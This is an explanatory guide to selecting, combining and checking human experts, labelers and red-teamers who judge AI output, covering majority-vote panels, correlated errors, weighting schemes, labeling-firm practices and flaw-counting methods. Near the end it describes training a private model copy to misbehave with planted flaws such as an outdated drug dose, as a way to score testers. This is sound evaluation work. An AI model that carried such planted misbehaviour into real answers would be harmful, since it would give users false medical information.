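Suppose a professor, a postdoc and a laboratory technician apply to grade the model's explanations. All three have run cell cultures for years, so they pass the screen. On a 20-question test, the professor gets 12 right, the postdoc 18 and the technician 17. If earlier candidates averaged 70% and the manager counts that average as 20 extra questions, the adjusted scores are 65%, 80% and 77.5%.

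A manager who relied on CVs would have hired the professor, who has only about a 6% chance of being more accurate than the postdoc. The technician has about a 40% chance of being more accurate than the postdoc, so the manager has little reason to prefer one of those two to the other.

The manager doesn't have to choose. If all three grade every explanation and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are. The probability of this is:

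*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ = 0.52 + 0.504 + 0.62 − 0.806 = 0.838

The panel is therefore right about 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the postdoc alone. The professor is the panel's weakest member but still improves it, because their vote matters only when the other two disagree, and it is right in 65% of those cases.

A panel also shows the manager which grades to doubt. These three would agree unanimously on about 42% of explanations, and they would be right on 96% of those. When they split, the majority would be right only 75% of the time, so the manager should spend any money for debates or laboratory tests on those explanations.

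Adding more people doesn't always help. If two more biologists who were each right 60% of the time joined the panel, the majority of five would be right only 82% of the time, even with independent errors. A very good expert may also do better alone. The manager should accept the postdoc's grade over the combined votes of the other two only if the postdoc is right more than about 86% of the time.

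### Why several good people usually beat the apparent best one

The best record, like the top test score, is usually partly due to luck. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists whom the *Wall Street Journal* surveyed for the second half of 2005. His forecasts for the first half of 2006 ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

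Averaging also cancels errors when some people guess too high and others too low, which many people don't expect. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about a committee of five whose film attendance forecasts were off by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average, and asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be. Most said 30, which is correct only if all five always err in the same direction.

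*The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early version of *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), compared three strategies: following the person with the best record, averaging everyone's judgments, and averaging those of a "small crowd" of the people with the best records. It used 40 sets of estimates from laboratory experiments, of quantities such as temperatures and prices, and some 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators by professional economists. The table shows each strategy's average error as a share of the average person's error, with people ranked on their whole record so far.

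| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the person with the best record | 75% | 90% |
| Average everyone | 63% | 79% |
| Average the top 2 to 10 people | 58% | 76% |

Averaging either the small crowd or the whole crowd clearly beat following one person. The small crowd's lead over the whole crowd was not statistically significant in either column, but it was significant for the economists when the researchers ranked them on the latest round alone. A company that pays each expert would prefer the small crowd even if the two were equally accurate.

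The best group size varied. In the economic data, the top three were enough to beat the whole panel when the ranking used the latest round, but it took six when it used the whole record. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that in the published paper, the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters beat the whole panel, and adding more economists made the average worse. The article also reports that when students guess the value of the nickels that would fit in a large water bottle, one student is off by $45 on average, two by $35 and three by $30. Adding a second person helps as much as going from 10 people to 50.

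People tend to pick too few experts. In each of 24 rounds, Mannes and colleagues had 80 students choose which of 11 economists' interest-rate forecasts to use. Half of the students could choose only one economist or the average of all 11, and they chose one economist 80% of the time. The other half could also average any group they liked, and they most often chose a group of two. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always averaging all 11. Always averaging the top two economists from the previous round would also have done worse than averaging all 11, while averaging the top three would have done slightly better.

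Other studies support using small groups of proven people. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that superforecasters had an advantage in both prediction markets and polls, and recommends that managers find and use small, select crowds. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri) found that in a large prediction contest involving both skill and luck, such groups could be picked in advance.

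The selection has to use real evidence of skill, though. In one experiment in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, the 32 participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable made worse predictions as a group than the full sample did. This may be partly because combining 32 people's predictions cancels out less error than combining 300 people's.

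A panel's average rarely beats every one of its members. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) examined nearly 10,000 rounds of economic forecasts and found that the average beat everyone in less than 2% of them. However, a novice could seldom have identified the members who were closer than the average beforehand.

Panels help most when their members are similarly skilled. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) simulated panels from the answers of 13 chiropractors and radiologists, who had each checked the same 300 lower-back X-rays for serious abnormalities. Panels of three, five, seven and nine all beat their average member, and going from one reader to three brought the largest gain. But the paper also cites earlier work, including studies of breast and skin cancer diagnosis, in which pooling people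 of very different skill gave worse results than relying on the best one.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

All of these gains shrink when panel members make the same mistakes. The effective panel size estimates how many independent experts would be worth as much as the actual panel:

effective size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of experts and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the error variance by *n*, but if the errors are correlated, averaging divides it only by the effective size. The formula is approximate for majority votes.

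The manager can estimate *r* from the test. Suppose two biologists are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 4% of questions. If they are both wrong on 12%, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.2), or 0.5. A 20-question test is too short to measure this well, so the manager should keep updating the estimate as the panel works.

| Correlation between errors | 3 experts | 5 experts | 9 experts | Any number |
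|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

Nine biologists whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent experts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that a panel can never provide more evidence than 1/*r* independent experts, where *r* is the correlation between its members' errors. Here that limit is 2, so hiring a hundred more biologists would add less than replacing one of the nine with someone who makes different mistakes.

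If the postdoc in the three-person panel trained the technician, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right about 81% of the time instead of 84%. If the technician is wrong on every explanation that the postdoc gets wrong, the figure falls to 79%, slightly below the postdoc's own accuracy. Unanimous grades are also right less often, 88% of the time instead of 96%. The manager would do better to replace the technician with an equally accurate person from another laboratory.

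Researchers have measured effective size most often in panels of AI models, which a company might use alongside its human experts or instead of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The right answer was the one most of 100 human labelers had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model. Independent voters with the same skills would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

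Using models from different companies helped very little. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different companies, so a manager who picks biologists from different employers should still compare their mistakes. Kohli also estimated that ten human labelers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That may be too high, because the human majority defined the right answer, so a mistake most labelers shared would not have counted as an error.

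A panel can be useful even when its effective size is small. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still beat every individual judge. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 AI judges, and the benefit of a larger panel leveled off at about three judges.

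### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

So far, every panel member has had an equal vote. The manager could instead give more weight to people with better test scores, as Cooke's classical model does. Its supporters cite 33 professional studies since 2006. In 26 of them, weighting by performance scored best on Cooke's combined measure of calibration and information. Weighting every expert's probabilities equally scored best in three, and averaging the experts' percentiles scored best in four.

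That comparison is biased toward performance weights because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. A fairer method sets the weights on some of the questions and tests them on the others. In these out-of-sample tests, performance weights are somewhat less well calibrated but still beat equal weights overall, and their lead grows as more questions are used to set the weights.

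In 2008 the decision researcher Robert Clemen calculated performance weights with one question left out at a time, tested them on that question, and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is unfair to performance weights, because leaving out a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight for that same question. Both sides have a point, but people who use the classical model have produced nearly all of the evidence from real studies, and the usual measure of accuracy is the score that the model was designed to improve. The evidence would be more convincing if independent researchers found the same advantage with a different measure.

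Performance weights also can't correct errors that the whole panel shares. When Kohli used the right answers to weight the nine AI judges by their accuracy, the panel's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%.

For yes-or-no votes in a small panel, weighting often doesn't change the decision. If the errors of the professor, postdoc and technician are independent, any two should outvote the third, and weights based on their shrunken scores would produce the same decisions as equal votes. A manager with a 20-question test should therefore exclude clearly weak candidates and give the others equal votes. Unequal weights are more useful with larger panels, numerical estimates and longer tests.

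David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed a different kind of weight in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*. They score each person by how much the group's accuracy changes when that person is left out, drop everyone who makes the group less accurate, and weight the rest by their contribution.

This method can reward someone whose own answers are not the most accurate. Suppose 50% of the cells in a culture will survive a treatment. The professor and the postdoc both predict 60%, and the technician predicts 35%. The technician has the largest error, but the average of the three predictions is about 52%. Removing the technician would change the average to 60%, while removing the professor or the postdoc would change it to 47.5%, so the technician contributes most to its accuracy. Because one question is weak evidence, the method averages each person's contribution over many questions.

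Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. The weights outperformed equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy, and did so again on economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. Most of the benefit came from identifying people who consistently did better than the crowd. The manager would need a fairly long record to use the method, since a person's contribution depends on everyone else's errors as well as their own.

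### Updating the weights as answers arrive

A test only shows how good people were on the day they took it, so the manager can use the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which computer scientists developed for combining experts' predictions, to keep the weights current. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, applies it to Goldman's novice/2-expert problem. Herrmann notes that the algorithm partly answers Goldman's question by changing it, because the novice can take a weighted average of the experts' predictions instead of choosing one expert.

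It works like this:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. For each question, collect a probability from every expert and take the weighted average.
3. When the answer arrives, give each expert a loss between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by *e*^(−*η* × loss), and go on to the next question.

The number *η* sets how fast the weights change. The loss can be the expert's Brier score for that question, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Cesa-Bianchi et al. use the unsquared gap in their example of forecasting rain, but that would give the manager's experts a reason to exaggerate.

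Suppose the professor gives a 0.9 probability that an explanation is correct, the postdoc 0.3 and the technician 0.4, and a laboratory then shows that it is wrong. Their losses are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.16. With *η* at 0.21, the professor's share of the total weight falls only slightly, from 33% to 30%, and the other two rise to about 35% each. Repeated mistakes like this would reduce the professor's share much further.

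The manager's regret is the difference between the manager's total loss and that of the expert who turns out to have been best. If *N* experts answer *T* questions and the manager sets *η* to √(8 ln *N* / *T*), the regret per question is at most:

√(ln *N* / (2*T*))

The standard textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, covers this result. For ten experts and 200 checked questions, the limit is √(2.303 / 400), or about 0.08. If the best of the ten has an average loss of 0.20, the manager's average loss can't exceed about 0.28. This holds for any sequence of questions and answers, even one that an enemy chose to mislead the manager, so the actual regret will usually be smaller. Halving the limit takes four times as many questions.

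The guarantee compares the manager only with the best single expert, so the manager can still do worse than the panel as a whole. After 200 yes-or-no questions, the postdoc would probably have about 74% of the weight, the technician 26% and the professor almost none. The weighted average would then always match the postdoc's answer, which is right 80% of the time, even though a majority vote would be right 84% of the time if the experts' errors were independent.

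The manager can avoid this by entering the panel's majority vote as a fourth "expert". Herrmann points out that the algorithm's experts don't have to be people trying to do well, so a rule can be one. If the majority is right 84% of the time, it should have about four fifths of the weight after 200 questions. If the panel's errors are closely linked, the weight will move to the postdoc instead.

### What the algorithm needs

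Herrmann stresses that the novice has to learn the answers eventually. The manager can therefore update the weights only when a laboratory result or some other check arrives. Some versions of the algorithm handle cases where the novice sees only some of the answers, but their guarantees are weaker. If the laboratory checks only the easy cases, the weights will favor people who are good at easy cases, so step 5 of the procedure calls for a random sample.

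The questions also have to form a sequence of similar tasks. Herrmann imagines a politician who wants certain experts to have more influence over environmental policy, though they predict badly there. The politician mixes environmental questions with military ones, on which the same experts do well, and calls them all "security". A manager could do the same by accident, by letting a biochemist earn weight on questions about proteins and then applying that weight to questions about contamination. Keeping separate weights for each subject solves the problem but leaves fewer questions for setting each weight. With ten experts and 100 questions per subject, the limit on regret rises from 0.08 to 0.11.

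Dishonest experts are harder to deal with. Herrmann describes research on an expert who wants to do as much damage as possible. In one setting, the expert's best strategy was to answer honestly until they had enough weight and then start lying. The analysis assumes that the liar knows the true answers in advance and can see everyone else's predictions, which is unlikely in practice. Each exposed lie also reduces the liar's weight. But a single false grade on an important item could do damage before the correct answer is known, so the manager should have other people review the grades on such items, even those from the expert with the best record.

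## Choosing specialist labelers

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it mainly needed labelers who shared its researchers' idea of a good answer. It hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, ranked a model's answers from best to worst, and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers did the first two tasks themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They also graded the replies, looking for an average of about 6 out of 7.

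The labelers who passed the screening test agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons between answers, while a second group from the same suppliers, who took no test, agreed on about 77%. This isn't a fair test of the screening, which was meant to find people who agreed with the researchers rather than with one another. But a developer can't assume that labelers who agree with one another have been carefully chosen.

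By 2025 OpenAI was recruiting people for their expertise. For HealthBench, a test of how well models handle conversations about health, 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries wrote criteria for grading answers to 5,000 conversations. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also reports how well an AI model, GPT-4.1, applied criteria like these. In five of the seven types of conversation, the model matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. A developer with good criteria may therefore gain little by paying physicians to apply them, and could instead pay them to write and check the criteria.

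*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Contributors had to have at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz after training. Professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which, and two graders agreed about 71% of the time. This figure doesn't show how accurate the graders were. They would agree this often if each were right about 82% of the time, assuming every comparison had one right answer and their errors were independent, but two excellent graders with different tastes might agree just as often.

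### How labeling firms recruit

Developers often use middlemen to hire specialist labelers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Micro1 and Scale AI's platform Outlier among the main ones, and reports that pay can exceed $150 an hour.

For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of these workers. One of them, Katya, had a graduate degree and had lost work in content marketing to AI. She answered a job advertisement, and an AI system interviewed her on camera, asking specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Her first project was to write requests for a chatbot, the ideal reply to each, and a "rubric", or checklist, for grading other replies. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

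The tests can be short. Mercor's advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions and answers. Applicants must be studying for a master's degree or have done so recently, or have a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" and two or three years' experience. They send a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a brief paid assessment.

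The assessment is probably the most informative of these steps if it resembles the job and has a reliable answer key. However, a brief test can only rule out clearly weak candidates. A background check may expose a false work history, and monitoring software records hours, but neither measures accuracy.

Whether reviewers improve accuracy depends on how the company uses their grades. Suppose labelers and reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. If the reviewer's grade always replaces the labeler's, 80% of the final grades will be right, so the company pays twice for the same accuracy. If the reviewer grades each item without seeing the first grade, and a third equally accurate person settles disagreements, about 90% will be right. The third person would need to grade 32% of the items.

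The firms' secrecy makes track records harder to use. Dzieza reports that one Mercor agreement lets workers describe their work only in general terms, such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain", so a biologist who has graded accurately for two years can't prove it to a new employer. A firm can still record each labeler's results on questions with known answers and use them when it next hires for its own projects.

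Labelers also need feedback to improve, but workers on Surge's platform often learn that the company has dismissed them only when they log in and find no tasks. The company can then lose a good labeler over one bad habit that feedback might have corrected.

### What a label is for

The right way to choose a labeler depends on why the developer wants the label. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for people whose judgments developers use to train models. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning with human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.)

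In the "extension" role, labelers apply the developer's views to cases the developer has no time to judge. The developer has no reason to keep a label it thinks is wrong. In the "evidence" role, labelers provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, so it would be irrational for the developer to ignore them just because they disagree with it. In the "authority" role, labelers have some standing to decide how the model should behave, even if nobody can show that their decision is correct.

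The table applies Coyne's distinctions to questions about a model that answers biologists.

| Purpose of the label | Example | Whom to choose | If labelers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does the answer follow our style guide? | People who judge as the developer would | Ask the developer |
| Evidence about a fact | Did the protein kill the cells? | People who are accurate on similar questions | Combine the answers, or run a test |
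| Evidence about opinion | Would most people find this answer offensive? | A representative sample, or people who predict others' views well | Record how many said yes |
| Authority | Should the model refuse requests like this one? | A random, representative group | Use a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

InstructGPT's screening test compared candidates' judgments with the researchers', which makes sense for extension but can be harmful when labelers are hired to know more than the staff. If the manager tested biologists against grades from the company's own staff, the test would reject a biologist who knew better. For factual questions, the answer key should come from a laboratory result or another source that doesn't depend on the developer's opinion.

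Agreement among labelers is also a reasonable check for extension and facts, where there is one answer. Coyne argues that it is unsuitable when labelers represent a population, because the population may be divided. Dropping labelers who often disagree with the rest, or giving them less weight as Dawid and Skene's algorithm and REALM do, could then remove a real minority view.

Expertise doesn't give a labeler authority either. Ten cell biologists may know better than anyone what an answer would help a stranger do, but they don't represent the people the model's behavior will affect. Coyne thinks holding the job doesn't in itself give a lone labeler any authority. A group might have some if it is a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to accept its decisions. If the developer overrules the group whenever it dislikes the result, the group is only advisory.

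Many labeling tasks mix these purposes. Someone who picks the "better" of two answers may be judging truth, style and risk at once, and the developer can't tell which one determined the choice. Coyne recommends splitting such tasks into separate questions. The manager could ask biologists whether the explanation is true, trained editors whether it follows the style guide, and a representative group whether the model should answer at all. This means recruiting and paying three sets of people, so it makes most sense for answers that could do serious harm.

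### Labelers who check AI suggestions

To save time, companies often have an AI system suggest labels and pay people to correct them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested who does this well. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The workers believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and included errors. Each worker checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

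A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. The half less favorable to AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. This held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The workers who hadn't taken the survey performed about as well as the half more favorable to AI.

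The high error rate probably helped the skeptics. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, and accepting every figure 43%. Suppose a skeptic catches 70% of wrong suggestions and accepts 75% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and accepts 80%. If four suggestions out of seven are wrong, the skeptic is right 72% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only one in ten is wrong, the enthusiast is right 78% of the time and the skeptic about 75%. At these rates, the skeptic is more accurate only when more than a third of the suggestions are wrong.

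A developer may prefer a labeler who is skeptical of AI suggestions, even when most of them are right, because a second person can review a mistaken objection, but nobody rechecks an error that the labeler accepted. Surveying candidates about their attitudes is a poor way to find skeptics, since candidates would soon learn which answers get them hired. Testing them on right and wrong suggestions, in about the proportions they would see at work, is safer.

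Skepticism also can't replace knowledge. Ordinary online workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. On one table, the suggested figure was right for a reason that only someone familiar with emissions accounting would know, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Specialists might have done much better on that table and on the errors that required understanding the rules.

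Beck and colleagues also offered half of the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference to accuracy. The workers may already have been trying their best, or the bonus may have been too small. For a typical worker, a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 was worth about 7.5 pence, or 4% of the £1.95 basic payment. The result is good evidence that small prizes for top scorers do little to improve accuracy, but it doesn't show how a physician would respond to a large bonus for every accurate month.

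Another group of workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They missed more errors, presumably because accepting a figure was less work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. A company that mainly wants to find the model's errors should let labelers flag them with one click and pay someone else to correct them.

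### How labeling teams judge quality

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had labeled data, nine of whom had also managed labeling projects. Eight of the ten had looked through some labels to see whether they seemed right, which several called a "sniff test". Seven had calculated how often labelers agreed, and four had compared labels with a trusted answer key.

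Looking through the labels is the most popular check, but it is the least useful to a novice. A lawyer can look through labels on contracts and notice that something is wrong, but the manager with the dead cell culture would only notice blank or garbled answers. Managers in the study knew that labelers could agree and still be wrong, but they measured agreement anyway, partly because reviewers and other outsiders expected a high figure.

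Giving the same person the same item twice tests whether their labels are consistent, and it needs no answer key. Few interviewees had ever done this, and one doubted that anyone had. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, only 56 of which reported such a check.

Bad labels can have several causes, and Harvey and colleagues distinguish five. The examples below apply them to the dead cell culture.

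| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A biologist misreads a date in the notebook | Give feedback or training, and drop people who don't improve |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't say how to grade a half-right explanation | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility | The notes don't record whether the medium was cloudy | Add the missing information or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | Biologists have different ideas of a "clear" explanation | Define "clear" or ask something more specific |
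| Identity | A chatbot answers a question about what biologists prefer | Replace the labeler |

A novice can often narrow down the cause of disagreement among labelers from its pattern. If one biologist disagrees with the others on many items, that biologist may be making errors or may be the only one who is right. If all the biologists disagree on the same few items, the cause is more likely to be the instructions or the data. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as carelessness, rejected many people's work and refused to pay for it. If a company replaces its labelers for this reason, the new ones will face the same unclear instructions, and the company may have lost its best people.

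### Rented accounts

A company may test one person and then unknowingly receive work from another. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade labelers' accounts, especially accounts from rich countries, where Outlier pays more. An owner can open an account with real identity documents, rent it to someone abroad and split the pay. The renter hides their location with a residential proxy, which makes their internet traffic appear to come from a home in the owner's country.

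One of the investigators posed as an account owner and offered to let others do the work for 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya replied. One claimed to work in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and said that the owner of a Canadian account was already paying him half. Another said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The investigators also paid $100 for an account and received nothing. The market clearly exists, but claims from sellers who cheat their customers are weak evidence of its size, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many accounts are false.

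Someone who rents another person's account may be good at the work, but the owner's degree and test score aren't evidence of the renter's ability. Possible signs of a rented account include a sudden change in accuracy or writing style, or activity around the clock. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and watches for suspicious behavior, but it didn't directly answer whether it could be certain who was doing the work.

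The manager can ask labelers, at unpredictable times, to show identification on a video call and answer a few questions with known answers while someone watches. With 500 labelers earning $60 an hour, a 15-minute check each month would cost $7,500 a month in labelers' pay, plus the time of the people running the calls. The company would also have to collect and protect more personal information.

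Automatic bans are cheaper, but they also ban honest people. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale kept lists of contractors suspected of cheating and of others it had "mistakenly banned". Suppose 2% of 10,000 accounts are false, and a filter flags 90% of those and 3% of the honest ones. It will flag 180 false accounts and 294 honest ones, so if every flag leads to a ban, about 62% of the banned accounts will be honest. Flagged contractors should therefore get a video call before they are banned.

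### Answers written by AI

Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" program, which helped train Google's AI systems, was meant to use authorities in relevant fields. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by *Inc.*, reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models. Scale AI still paid them in many cases.

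Real experts use chatbots too. Dzieza describes a retail specialist whose job was to write requests that a model couldn't handle. The target time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

The harm done when labelers use AI depends on the purpose of the label. If the company wants to know what people prefer, an AI-written answer is worthless even when it sounds sensible. If it wants facts, a biologist who uses a chatbot and checks its claims may be more accurate than one who works alone. But if the biologist just copies the chatbot's answer, the company is paying for an opinion it could have got directly from a chatbot for almost nothing.

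Monitoring software is the firms' usual defense. Eastern Eye reports that tools used on Scale's workers can track activity and take screenshots, though a source told the paper the tools are meant to ensure accurate pay. The retail specialist switched off her monitoring software, and anyone can consult a chatbot on a second device. The software also upsets honest workers, some of whom may leave.

A better check is to look for a popular model's unusual mistakes in labelers' answers, but someone has to find items that bring out these mistakes and replace those items as the models improve. The company could also allow AI tools but ask labelers to answer on their own first, then record what the tool suggested and whether they changed their mind. This takes longer per item and relies partly on honesty, but it gives labelers less reason to hide their use of AI.

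### Work outside a specialty

Hiring an expert doesn't help if the work has nothing to do with their expertise. Down (2026) reports in *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that Scale recruited people in fields such as medicine, physics and economics, supposedly to refine advanced AI systems. The company also paid tens of thousands of people for jobs that included combing through Instagram accounts and transcribing pornography soundtracks.

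Having a physicist tag Instagram pictures wastes money but probably does little damage. A mismatch is more dangerous when the work looks close enough to the person's field that nobody objects. Dzieza explains that a developer may first ask for chemists and later want only organic chemists. Until the firm changes the team, an inorganic chemist may keep grading organic reactions, and a manager who sees "PhD in chemistry" on the list would not notice the problem. Workers who need the money and fear losing their place have little reason to speak up.

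The simplest way to discourage labelers from answering outside their field is to give them an "outside my specialty" button and pay them for the time they spent reading the item. Some labelers will use the button to avoid hard questions, so the company should mix in known-answer questions that are hard but clearly within each person's field, and watch for people who skip those. It should also keep a separate accuracy score for each kind of task. Both steps leave fewer people available for each item, so projects take longer and the company needs more labelers. Separate scores also require more known-answer questions.

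### Rushed tasks

Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. On a later project, Katya had to write rubrics and also find requests that the model failed, in the same time as before and for $8 an hour less. Ten people who trained Google's AI also complained of ever tighter deadlines, in an investigation quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

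Haste may make labelers less accurate. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers who spent longer on the whole task were somewhat more accurate when the analysis controlled for their other characteristics, although the simple correlation was close to zero. The experiment didn't assign time limits, so the slower workers may just have been more careful people. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who answered the most questions also tended to be less accurate.

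The company's own records may understate how long tasks take. Another Mercor worker, Chris, saw colleagues admit in the project's chat that they had run over the target time, and by the next day they were gone. He began switching off the monitoring software while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when a task took too long. A manager looking at his recorded hours would conclude that the target was realistic and might shorten it again.

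To find a reasonable time limit, the manager can randomly assign labelers different limits on items with known answers and compare their accuracy. Suppose they are right 70% of the time with three and a half hours per item and 90% of the time with five. At $50 an hour, those limits cost $175 and $250 per item. The longer limit raises the cost per correct item only from $250 to about $278, and it cuts the number of wrong items per thousand from 300 to 100. If accuracy hardly changed, the shorter limit would be better. The trial works only if labelers report their hours truthfully, so the company has to pay for overruns and stop dismissing people who admit to them.

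## Choosing red-teamers and outside evaluators

Unlike labelers, who answer questions that someone else has picked, red-teamers have to decide what to ask. A biologist who could grade nearly every answer correctly might still miss a model's worst flaw by never asking about it. Red-teamers do need to know the field to recognize a dangerous or faulty answer, but a test with known answers measures only that knowledge, not how well they search for flaws.

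The manager should judge red-teamers by the serious flaws they find and how broadly they test. An outside evaluator has to tell other people how far they can rely on a model, so the manager should ask whether the evaluator gave only as much assurance as the tests justified.

### Counting flaws

Counting reports favors people who report trivial flaws or report one flaw in ten wordings. Before testing starts, the manager can agree on a severity scale with the developer's engineers, such as 25 points for a serious flaw, 5 for a moderate one and 1 for a minor one. Several reports with the same cause should count as one, and whoever scores the reports shouldn't know who submitted them.

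Suppose a manager gives testers 1 point for each minor flaw they find, 5 for each moderate flaw and 25 for each serious one. A tester who finds 30 minor flaws gets 30 points, while one who finds two serious and two moderate flaws gets 60. If a serious flaw were worth only 10 points, they would tie, so the manager should check whether a ranking depends on the scale.

Testers should also keep a log of what they tried. If the manager cares about eight subjects in five languages, there are 40 combinations, and a tester who tried 32 of them has covered 80%. Finding no problems in 32 combinations is more reassuring than finding none in four, although the log can't show how skillfully the tester searched.

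A manager who doesn't know the field can compare testers by how many planted flaws they find. The developer trains a private copy of the model to misbehave in ways the testers don't know about, such as giving an outdated dose for one drug. Each tester then searches the same copy for the same number of hours.

Planted flaws also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a tester finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, along with 18 real ones. If the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, the tester has found about 60% of them too, so there are about 30 real flaws and 12 are still hidden. With only 20 planted flaws, the tester's true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 38% to 82%, which would put the total number of real flaws between about 22 and 47.

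Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because the people who planted them had to think of them first. It may be more realistic to test red-teamers on an old version of the model, with flaws that the developer has fixed but never published.

### Flaws that nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of hidden flaws without planting any. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has marks.

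Suppose one tester finds 20 flaws and a second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second tester found half of the first tester's flaws. If the second tester is equally good at finding all the others, 15 is half of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. The estimate has a standard error of about 3.4, so there could easily be no flaws left, or more than ten.

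The formula assumes that the two searches are independent. If the testers share ideas or follow the same manual, they will find many of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the subjects between them, they will find few of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too high.

The estimate will also be too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, even if the testers never speak to each other. For example, a model might have 20 easy flaws, each of which a tester has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. Two testers would find about 20 flaws each and share about 16. The formula would give a total of about 25, which implies that they missed only one, but they would have missed about 36. The manager should therefore treat the result as a minimum, unless the testers deliberately searched in different places.

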